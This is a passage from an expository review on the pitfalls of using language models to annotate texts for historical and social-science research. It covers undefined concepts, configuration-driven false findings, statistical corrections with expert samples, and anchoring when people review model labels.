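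The historian's prompt, "Does the writer express doubt?", doesn't define doubt, so the model applies a meaning shaped by the mostly recent texts it was trained on and by its developer's further training. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, calls language models "hermeneutic instruments" because they help shape an interpretation as well as process the text. Zaghouani also distinguishes labels that researchers assume mean the same everywhere from labels that they adapt to a particular setting with a codebook (a written guide to applying the labels). Under a codebook for these letters, "with great diffidence" might not count as doubt when a junior man is writing to a senior one.

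Suppose the model replies that a passage is "courteous, with some possible hesitation". The code needs a rule to turn this into "doubt" or "no doubt". If the historian had a chatbot write the code, the rule may be that any reply not beginning with "yes" means "no doubt", and perhaps nobody has considered whether that is sensible.

Finally, the historian calculates a percentage of either passages or writers, and spreadsheet and charting software can plot both. Counting passages gives one man who wrote 600 letters as much weight as 600 people who wrote one each, assuming the letters are of similar length, while counting writers gives him the weight of one person.

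The historian therefore knowingly chose the collection, the search phrase, the prompt and perhaps the way of counting. Developers and default settings determined the rest, and the bar chart shows none of it. The software treated every letter alike, but that doesn't prevent errors when the letters follow different conventions, as they would if manners became plainer. Zaghouani warns that even small systematic biases in labels can compound in later analysis.

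### How SPECTER learned similarity from citations

SPECTER, a model for comparing scientific papers, shows how a sensible choice for one purpose can become a hidden assumption in another. In *SPECTER*, Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020) set out to represent whole documents. Models like BERT learned from words and sentences, without information about how one document relates to another. The researchers took this information from citations, so nobody had to label pairs of papers by hand. SPECTER beat competing models on a benchmark of seven tasks, including recommending papers and predicting citations.

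In their preprint, Simons and colleagues note that citations reflect institutional ties, disciplinary norms and rhetorical strategy as well as intellectual connections. They are particularly concerned about studies that measure a paper's originality by its distance from earlier papers. Suppose two rival laboratories have the same idea and refuse to cite each other's work. If SPECTER has learned to place their papers far apart, the later paper may seem more original than it is.

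Simons and colleagues don't measure how large this distortion is. SPECTER places a new paper by its title and abstract, so shared vocabulary should bring the rivals' papers somewhat closer. Cohan and colleagues describe the use of citations in their abstract, but that choice is no longer visible when somebody else downloads the model and reports its distances as "semantic similarity". This can happen even in research on AI's effects on science, such as Hao and colleagues' study, which measured the range of topics with a later version of SPECTER.

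### What the groupings of "theory" and "Planck" captured

Clustering software groups items whose embeddings are close together, and a researcher then has to decide what the groups mean. In the study of "theory" that Simons and colleagues describe, Kleymann and colleagues (2022) trained BERT further on the journal articles and obtained an embedding for every occurrence of the word. A group based on grammar instead of meaning might contain every use of "theory of", whether the writer meant the theory of evolution or a theory of the novel.

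The results for "Planck" were better, partly because the task was easier. For *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), Simons labelled 2,900 occurrences of the word in physics papers and 1,186 in Wikipedia articles, using a list of 21 senses, including the physicist, the constant and the Planck space mission. Clustering software then grouped occurrences of the most common senses, using embeddings from five models. Simons scored the groups for purity, where 1 means every group contains a single sense. On the physics papers, three models trained on physics or astronomy scored above 0.95, while general-purpose BERT reached 0.92 at best.

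These scores show that the models can recover a classification that an expert already has. Simons chose the senses and set the number of groups to match, which a researcher exploring an unfamiliar concept could not do. With five or six senses, even the best models tended to split a frequent sense, such as the space mission, into several groups, leaving fewer for the rarer senses.

Simons then had the software sort more than 300,000 unlabelled occurrences from physics papers into five groups. PhysBERT, a model trained on physics papers, produced the clearest groups, but one of them combined Planck's law with Planck's constant. That doesn't matter in a study of the space mission, but a historian of quantum theory would probably want to keep them apart. BERT split the mission between two groups and mixed one of them with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes random motion. Although the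 two models divided the senses differently, with both of them the mission became the most common sense between 2012 and 2013, around the time the European Space Agency released the mission's first map of the whole sky.

The software would have produced five groups whether or not "Planck" had five senses. Simons could check those groups against thousands of labels and the known history of the mission, and Kleymann and colleagues could tell that their result was disappointing because they knew what kind of distinction they were looking for. A historian who asks the software to sort doubtful passages into two groups will get two groups, and may name them "sincere" and "polite" when the software has separated long sentences from short ones.

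### When a procedure can be inspected and repeated

None of this makes unaided reading more objective. A historian who reads 300 letters and concludes that naturalists grew more confident has also selected sources, defined doubt and weighed awkward cases, and has probably recorded little of it. Footnotes let a colleague look up the quoted letters, but they don't show how the historian read the others, or whether the historian, like Worthington, dismissed the irregular ones as accidents.

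With a pipeline, a critic can open the file of labels, find the diffident young naturalist under "doubt", change the rule and run the analysis again. If the decline in doubt disappears, the critic has shown that it depended on the rule, which years of argument about Victorian manners might not have settled. Writing the steps down also forces researchers to decide matters they might otherwise have left vague. Simons and colleagues report a similar argument by Liesegang and Gläser, that using language models to analyse citations forces researchers to make implicit decisions explicit but can also turn a fragile assumption into a systematic error. A bad rule produces the same mistake every time, so its errors don't cancel out over 10,000 letters, as a tired reader's slips partly might.

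How much of the work a colleague can inspect and repeat depends on the model. A model that the historian downloads and runs on a local computer stays the same until the historian replaces it. The historian can save the embeddings, similarity scores and thresholds, and a colleague with a suitable computer can run the same model again. If the developer has kept the training data secret, however, the colleague can find out which label the model gave a letter but not why.

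A commercial model can offer some of this if the company sells access to a fixed version and the historian keeps the prompts, settings, retrieved passages and answers. A colleague can then check each label against its letter and repeat the analysis for as long as the company offers that version, although the answers may vary a little from run to run. The defence fails if the historian used an ordinary chatbot and kept only the percentages. A colleague who then got 26% where the historian got 19% could not tell whether the historian had made a mistake or the company had changed the model. Zichert and Simons list unclear version updates among the obstacles to reproducing such work, and Messeri and Crockett note that companies often treat their models as trade secrets.

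For interpretive scholars, the saved labels are probably more useful than the ability to repeat the analysis. Getting the same result twice shows only that the procedure is stable. Somebody has to read the labels alongside the letters to find out whether the procedure detected doubt or politeness.

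## How small set-up choices change a study's findings, and what statistical checks repair

A historian who reads a model's labels alongside the letters will find mistakes, since every model makes some, and these may or may not change the article's conclusion. The historian also needs to know whether another reasonable model, prompt or definition of doubt would have changed it. Social scientists have tested this on a large scale, mostly with tweets, news articles and political texts. They have also worked out how to correct a result with a few hundred expert labels, although the correction misses some real effects and assumes that experts can agree on the right label.

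### What LLM hacking means

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" to mean that a researcher's choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers analyse the same data in different ways until a result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. LLM hacking happens earlier, while the model is producing the data, and it can be accidental, as when a historian picks one sensible prompt in good faith and wrongly finds a decline in doubt.

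In their notation, φ is a configuration and Φ is the set of all reasonable ones. The true conclusion is θ*, and θ̂(φ) is the conclusion that configuration φ leads to. LLM hacking is then

L(φ) = 1[θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*]

where the right-hand side equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The risk of LLM hacking is the average of L over the reasonable configurations:

Risk = E[L(φ)], with φ drawn at random from Φ

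If three out of ten reasonable set-ups would show a false decline in doubt, a historian who picks one of the ten at random has a 30% risk of reaching that false conclusion. Baumann and colleagues also define feasibility, the measure that matters to somebody who wants to cheat. It is 1 if at least one reasonable set-up leads to a particular wrong conclusion.

To estimate both, they took 37 annotation tasks from 21 social-science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models with at least five prompts per task and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For every hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's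 labels, and counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from the human labels.

A conclusion could be wrong because the model's labels showed a difference that the human labels did not (a false positive), missed a difference that the human labels showed, or showed it in the opposite direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

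Risk = (false-positive rate + missed-effect rate + reversed-effect rate) / 2

### How often the conclusions were wrong

The table gives some of Baumann and colleagues' results, in per cent. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Source of the labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
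| Llama 3.2, 1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time, which is hardly better than labelling texts at random. Random labels, however, rarely produce a false positive. The models produced one for about a quarter of the hypotheses with no real difference, far more than the 5% that the significance test is supposed to allow. They must therefore have made more mistakes in one of the two groups of texts, as would happen if a model mistook old-fashioned manners for doubt.

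Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, they were a poor guide to its size. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings came within 10% of the true size. The overall risk of a wrong finding ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. A historian's question about doubt is probably more like the high-risk tasks.

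The 31% figure partly reflects the all-or-nothing significance test. If the human labels put a result just inside the threshold and the model's labels put it just outside, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two results are nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold, but they were still substantial far from it. The study's test was also too easy in one respect. Baumann and colleagues wanted clean reference labels, so they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which would exclude texts like the diffident young naturalist's letter.

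Deliberate cheating proved easy. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, hidden 98.1% of the real differences and reversed 68.3% of them. With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%. A reader who sees one configuration in the published article can't tell how many others the researcher tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers publicly commit to an analysis using the next model to be released, which they can't have tried out. This would be a good defence against cheating, but it wouldn't help an honest researcher who happens to choose a bad configuration.

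All 18 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five points. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole test with current models, so 31% should not be quoted as their error rate. Several studies from 2026 test parts of the problem on newer models.

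### Which choices matter most

Wording the prompt carefully seems to prevent fewer wrong conclusions than most people would expect. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find what predicted a wrong conclusion. The task accounted for 20.8% of the explained variation and the accuracy of the labels for 7.7%. Including examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and making the prompt more detailed accounted for even less. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the regression explained only 15% of the total variation and counted label accuracy separately, although a good prompt works largely by making the labels more accurate.

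Wording mattered for some older, small models. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had GPT-4o mini sort questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person or a number. Its accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%. The worst prompt began "If someone asks the following question", and the best told the model to examine the question's meaning. Few researchers would think this difference worth reporting. Taking a majority vote across ten prompts made the labels much steadier and somewhat more accurate.

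In more recent work, the choice of model matters far more than the wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether answers from late-2025 chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were safe. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular answers and their different reactions to the prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall estimate, while prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. The choice of model can also change the size of a published finding. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on science writing and found that the estimated treatment effect ranged from 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B scoring the texts to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B.

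Messing also explains why a large collection makes the problem worse. Researchers usually calculate a margin of error from the number of texts, so the margin shrinks as the collection grows, but the error from picking one model and one prompt stays the same size. In Messing's examples on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Averaging over several models and prompts reduces the error from model and prompt choice, but only to the extent that the models don't share the same mistakes.

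The way researchers set up a labelling task affects the results from both language models and people. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 reasonable task designs. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The typical kappa was 0.91 when they repeated a run and 0.76 when they changed the design. The models' estimates of the share of offensive or hateful tweets varied by up to 5.7 percentage points across the designs. This was nearly twice the variation among human annotators, whose estimates differed by about three points across five versions of their instructions.

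### Definitions change more than wording does

The historian's most important choice is probably what to count as doubt. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such choices on three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They took rival definitions of six concepts, such as protest, terrorism and hate speech, from widely used datasets and studies. Each model then labelled the same texts under each definition. For comparison, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules.

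Switching to a rival definition changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording the prompt changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. The definition mattered more than the wording for every concept and model. Both of the highest figures come from Sonnet's labels for fake news. The texts there were single sentences that lacked the facts the definitions required, and Sonnet tended to give every text in a batch the same label. The results for protest are more informative, with a new definition changing 47.1% of Sonnet's labels and new wording changing 12.0%. In a small check on assassination, running an identical prompt again changed about as many of Sonnet's labels as rewording it did, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be randomness.

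One of the texts described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school-board member to resign. One protest dataset requires at least three participants and another requires at least 50. All three models included the event under the first rule and excluded it under the second, citing the minimum. Sonnet counted 8.8% of 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest of five definitions and 72.0% under the loosest. These gaps are larger than in an ordinary collection because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. The result is still partly good news, because the models were following the definitions and all three ranked them in the same order from strict to loose.

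Researchers often don't give the model a definition to follow. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurements made with language models in 27 articles from eight leading journals. For 29 of the 50, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. The historian's prompt, "Does the writer express doubt?", also leaves "doubt" undefined. The articles reported no validation for eight of the measurements. Researchers who did validate their measurements mostly only compared the model's labels with some reference, usually human labels.

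### How 90% agreement can hide a false trend

Suppose the historian has a model label each of the 10,000 letters, 5,000 from each half of the century, as expressing doubt or not. The model labels 36% of the early letters and 24% of the late ones as expressing doubt, a decline of 12 percentage points. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the decline looks certain.

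Experts on nineteenth-century correspondence then label 100 random letters from each half. They don't see the model's labels, which might influence theirs.

| | Early letters | Late letters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by experts | 100 | 100 |
| Doubt, according to the experts | 24 | 24 |
| Doubt, according to the model | 36 | 24 |
| Wrongly marked as doubt by the model | 14 | 2 |
| Doubt missed by the model | 2 | 2 |

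The model's labels match the experts' on 180 of the 200 letters, or 90%, which many researchers would report as a successful validation. But the experts' labels show no decline. The model wrongly marked 14 early letters and only two late ones as expressing doubt, perhaps because it misclassified old politeness formulas such as "with great diffidence". Its errors vary with the letter's date, which is the variable the historian is studying.

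Agreement figures can't reveal this because they pool all the letters. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even labels that are 95% accurate can bias a result if the errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. A correct total can also hide errors, as in the late letters, where the model's two false marks and two misses cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a much worse case in Zephyr, an old 7-billion-parameter model. It put the share of hate speech in a set of tweets at 43.0%, which was exactly right, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly marked 23.9% of the others as hateful.

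### Correcting the result with a random sample

The experts' labels can do more than expose the problem. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning, which uses a random sample of expert labels to correct the model's labels for the whole collection. It gives every text the value

Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

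Ŷ is the predicted label, which in the simplest version is the model's label, 1 for doubt and 0 for no doubt. Y is the expert's label on the same scale. R is 1 if the text is in the expert sample and 0 if it isn't, so a text that no expert has read keeps its predicted label. π is the probability that a text enters the sample. The researcher must know π, and it must be above zero for every text. If the sample is 100 letters out of 5,000, π is 0.02.

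Dividing by 0.02 is the same as multiplying by 50, because each letter in the sample stands for 50 in the collection. An early letter that the model wrongly marked gets the value 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49, and one whose doubt it missed gets 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50. Every other letter keeps its 1 or 0. The model marked 1,800 early letters. The 14 false marks in the sample take 700 off that total and the two misses add 100, which leaves 1,200, or 24% of the early letters. Among the late letters, the corrections cancel out and the share stays at 24%, so the corrected figures no longer show a decline.

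The method works because the researcher controls the sampling. If the sample were drawn many times, R would average π, so R/π would average 1 and the whole expression would average Ŷ + Y − Ŷ, which is Y. This is true however bad the model is. A better model makes the differences between Y and Ŷ smaller, which makes the estimate more precise. In the full version, Ŷ comes from a second statistical model, trained on the expert sample to predict the experts' labels from the language model's labels and other information about the text. Researchers divide the texts into groups and predict each group with a version trained on the others, so that no version predicts a text it was trained on.

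For the letters, the corrected decline is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 8.4 points. The margin depends on the variance of Y − Ŷ within the sample, which is 0.1456 for the early letters and 0.04 for the late ones, and 1.96 × √((0.1456 + 0.04)/100) is about 0.084. If the historian used only the expert labels, the decline would also be zero, but with a margin of 11.8 points. To match the corrected margin without the model, the experts would have to read nearly 200 letters from each half instead of 100, so the model's labels are useful even though the trend they showed was false.

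In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate. They found the same kind of improvement in real data when they tested the correction on 18 datasets. In one, a model labelled misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Intervals based on its labels contained the true share 0.6% of the time, and adding 100 expert labels and the correction raised this to 96.2%. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points, modestly lower than the 5.0 from using the expert labels alone. There was almost no gain for toxic language, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time.

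The correction applies to averages and comparisons. A value of −49 has no sensible meaning for an individual letter, and the historian still doesn't know which of the 9,800 letters outside the sample the model got wrong, so anyone who wants to quote a letter as an example of doubt has to read it. The method also requires the whole collection to be available when the experts draw their sample, so it can't correct for letters that families burned. A historian who uses the labels only to decide what to read next needs little of this, because no published claim depends on the percentages.

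### Real effects that the correction misses

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent LLM hacking. People labelled texts chosen at random, texts where the model reported low confidence, or texts where a second model predicted errors. The researchers then used the human labels alone, combined them with the model's labels, or combined them and applied a statistical correction such as design-based supervised learning. When they used a model's labels, they picked the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used whichever model did best on the human-labelled texts.

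When researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, they got false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses that had no real difference. With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate was around 10%. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives sharply, in the best case to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. Picking the best model for the task lowered the overall risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o, and how the researchers chose the texts for people to label made little difference.

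Corrected estimates can still miss real effects. If doubt in the letters had truly fallen by six points, a margin of 8.4 points would leave the historian unable to tell the decline from zero. Halving the margin would take four times as many expert labels, or 800 letters instead of 200. Uncorrected labels would be more likely to show the decline, but they also show declines that never happened, so a historian who wants to report a new finding is better off with the wider margin. An estimate of zero with that margin would not show that nothing changed, since it is compatible with a fair-sized rise or fall.

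On average, the most effective protection was to drop the model and use 1,000 human labels, which lowered the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%. This is consistent with Egami and colleagues' finding that their correction helped most when the model was accurate, because the average includes many tasks on which the models were poor and the correction could do little. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as free of error, so the remaining 20% arose because 1,000 texts were too few. A small study with perfect labels would have had much the same problem before language models existed.

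### When correcting for known error rates backfires

An older, simpler correction can do more harm than good. It uses the expert sample to estimate the model's true-positive rate (the share of doubtful letters it marks) and false-positive rate (the share of other letters it marks), then divides the observed difference by the gap between these rates. If the model makes mistakes at the same rates in both halves of the century, its errors only shrink a real difference, and the division restores the difference to its true size.

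In the letters example, the model marks 44 of the 48 doubtful letters, or 91.7%, and 16 of the 152 others, or 10.5%. The gap is 81.1 points, and dividing the apparent 12-point decline by 0.811 gives 14.8 points. The true decline is zero, so the correction makes the error larger. Calculating these rates separately for early and late letters would give the right answer, 24% for both periods, but the historian would first have to suspect that the model's errors depend on the date.

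Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Researchers have long reported that discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate. With each level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd workers' labels but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points.

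The word "you" caused the false rise in toxicity with thread depth. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. People write "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering somebody, so Haiku's mistakes increased with depth. When Yue replaced "you" with third-person words, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

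Haiku is Anthropic's small model, but the larger Sonnet 5.5 also produced a false rise. Revising the prompt didn't solve the problem. Telling Haiku that addressing somebody is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse, and among four candidate prompts, the one whose labels agreed best with the crowd's gave a larger distortion than the standard prompt. Yue also proved that, on these comments, even a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than those Baumann and colleagues tested, but researchers still can't assume that the remaining mistakes are harmless.

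Design-based supervised learning avoids this weakness because it corrects each sampled text instead of applying one error rate to all of them. It can still give margins that are too narrow when the expert sample is small and a few unusual texts strongly influence the result. In Yue's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 79% of the time. Yue's own method, Threadsafe, has people label more of the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict, and its intervals were about a quarter narrower with 1,000 labels or more. A thousand well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise. Labeling that many comments is a lot of work for one historian, though perhaps not for a funded project.

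### When experts read the same letter differently

All of these corrections treat the expert's label as the truth. Egami and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, and it is the most serious one for interpretive scholarship. Mamaev and colleagues note that this assumption can fail even with careful experts, because a text may not contain the information the definition requires. A news report may not give the size of a crowd, and a letter from 1831 may not show whether its writer was unsure or merely polite. A later version of design-based supervised learning uses the majority vote of a panel of experts and adds their disagreement to the margin of error. This is reasonable if the experts disagree because of slips, but if they have different and defensible ideas of what counts as doubt, the method adopts the majority's idea and treats the other as noise.

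The experts in the letters example decided not to count polite diffidence as doubt. Suppose other historians count any expression of hesitation, because they think the change over the century was in how scientists presented their claims. The model would then have been right to mark the 14 early and two late letters that the experts considered errors. Doubt would appear in 38 of the early letters and 26 of the late ones, and the formula would give a decline of 12 points with a margin of about 3.9. The same letters, model and formula therefore show no sign of a decline under the experts' definition and a clear decline under the other.

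Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models to annotate contested concepts when disagreement among experts is meaningful. That is too strict where scholars can write down their rival definitions. Mamaev and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis ran the same statistical model with twelve definitions of civil war. Factors such as oil and mountainous terrain predicted war under only some definitions, while income and population predicted it more consistently. A historian could likewise have a language model label the letters under both definitions of doubt, have experts check a sample for each, and publish both results. Language models make such repeated labelling much less work than it was in 2004.

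The advice is sounder when scholars share a definition and still disagree about a particular letter. One scholar may know that the young naturalist had already announced the discovery to friends and conclude that he was only being polite, while another sees real hesitation in a crossed-out sentence. Collecting more expert labels would show how often such disagreements occur, but not which reading of the letter is right.

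## Why human review of model suggestions often fails as a check

Expert labels can expose a model's mistakes only if the experts judge the material independently. To save work, researchers often have people review the model's labels instead. The historian would open each letter with "doubt" or "no doubt" already filled in, and change the label where it seemed wrong. People who start from a suggestion tend to end up close to it, so this review is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even though a person approves every label. Their approval then makes the model look more accurate than it is.

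### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first value they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little. On one later account, people stop adjusting as soon as they reach an answer that seems acceptable.

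If that is right, interpretive work should be especially prone to anchoring, because several answers are acceptable and the suggestion is often one of them. A historian who reads the young naturalist's letter with the suggestion "doubt" next to it takes the words "with great diffidence" as confirmation, but would take them as good manners if the suggestion were "no doubt". Unlike automation bias, anchoring requires no special trust in machines, and it can occur when people don't know where a suggestion came from.

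### An experiment with community conversations

The most direct evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment in which 410 online crowdworkers labelled excerpts from recorded community conversations. Most worked on a set of 200 excerpts from New York, where small groups had discussed Covid-19 and their vaccine decisions. Community workers had written the 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second set of 200 came from conversations in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

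A control group saw only the excerpts. Other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, presented in one of three ways: as a list under the excerpt, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted in the form. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model.

The suggestions did not make people faster. On the New York excerpts, the control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while the groups that saw suggestions averaged between 66 and 91, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Still, people who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the community better. They did about as well as the control group on test questions with fairly obvious answers, so they had not simply stopped reading.

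Their labels were very different, though. For each excerpt, Schroeder and colleagues calculated

R = |A ∩ H| / |A|

where A is the set of labels GPT-4 suggested and H is the set the annotators chose, so R is the share of GPT-4's suggestions that people also chose. The table gives the averages for New York, depending on how many of the five annotators had to agree.

| Votes needed | Control group | Groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions |
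|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover all three forms, so telling people the suggestions came from AI can't have made them much more cautious. Llama's suggestions had a smaller effect, with 65% overlap at three votes.

A change this large can alter a study's findings. The label "Basing decisions on data" was for speakers who had considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The control group applied it to four excerpts, making it by far the rarest of the three personal motivations. The group that saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, tying it with "Getting back to normal" for second place. A health department deciding whether to publish more vaccine data might reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though people had approved both.

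### How review makes both the model and the reviewers look good

Researchers usually report a model's accuracy on such a task as an F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the ground truth, recall is the share of the ground-truth labels that the model found, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so a model scores 1 only if it finds every label and adds none. Measured against the control group's labels, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47. Measured against the labels of people who had seen its list, it was 0.79. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Neither model had become any better at the task. On "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", GPT-4 went from 0.28, which few researchers would accept, to 0.82, which many would.

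This validation is circular because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it is scored against. A research team with only the reviewed labels would see the good score and could not know about the poor one.

Agreement between annotators, the other usual sign of quality, also becomes misleading. When people working separately choose the same label, it is reasonable to think that the label is clear and that they have understood it. But when they have all seen the same suggestion, they may agree because of it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier studies that reported high-quality labels from review. It adds that people working alone tend to make random mistakes, whereas the mistakes that survive review are more systematic.

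Suppose the experts who labelled 200 of the naturalists' letters had reviewed the model's labels instead of working blind, and had let half of its 20 mistakes stand, spread evenly across the different kinds of mistake. The model would then match the experts on 95% of the letters instead of 90%. The experts' labels would show doubt in 30 of the early letters and 24 of the late ones, a decline of six percentage points where the blind labels showed none. Correcting the full collection with these labels would reproduce the false decline. The margin of error would also shrink as the experts deferred more, because they would disagree with the model less often. In this case it would fall from 8.4 points to about 6.1, making the wrong answer look more precise.

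Researchers still validate models by asking people to review the models' labels. For *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments that AI agents had posted covertly in a field experiment, a model labelled 400 passages for cognitive biases and two annotators marked each label right or wrong. The researchers then compared the model's original labels with the corrected ones, which mainly shows how often the annotators accepted the model's labels. The annotators had to explain their disagreements in writing, which may have made them more careful, or just less willing to disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used a smaller sample but a much better test, in which two clinically trained annotators coded 60 emotional-support responses without seeing the models' labels.

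### Do experts resist?

GPT-4 is an old model, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. They cite an earlier study by Choi and colleagues (2024) in which analysts listed the topics in a set of documents. Analysts who had seen a language model's list produced different lists from those who had not.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted this design for six analysts reading improvement plans by school principals in Missouri. The pair who worked without AI listed 15 topics. A pair who first saw the model's eight topics listed only eight, broader ones. When all six later applied an agreed list of topics to new plans, they matched the model's choices 55% of the time without suggestions and 73% with them. Agreement among the analysts also rose, from a kappa of 0.57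 to 0.71. The New York experiment found the same pattern, but six people are too few to estimate its size reliably.

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The same annotators labeled online comments about the housing market, first by themselves and then by correcting a model's labels. In the second round they agreed with each other much more, and they used the labels in different proportions. Practice could explain some of the extra agreement. But differences between the comments in the two rounds probably don't explain the new proportions, because the model's own labels did not shift in a similar way.

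Experts do reject many suggestions. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that experts extracting details of events from news reports adopted the AI's version 60% of the time and worked 25% faster. The adoption rate alone can't show whether the AI's versions anchored the experts, because they should have adopted the correct ones.

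The best counter-evidence comes from *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019). Schulz, Meyer and colleagues gave specialists suggested labels for the reasoning in written diagnoses, a task they describe as hard for both people and machines. The suggestions made the specialists faster and better at the task without noteworthy bias. Models in 2019 made more obvious mistakes than current ones, so the specialists may have found it easier to ignore bad suggestions. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that anchoring is equally strong in all expert work.

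Reviewers also miss some kinds of mistake more often than others. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions, but in which the researchers had planted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definition of what to count, although the rules were on the screen. Nearly all the mistakes a historian has to catch in labels for "doubt" are of this last kind.

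### Anchored, or persuaded by better labels?

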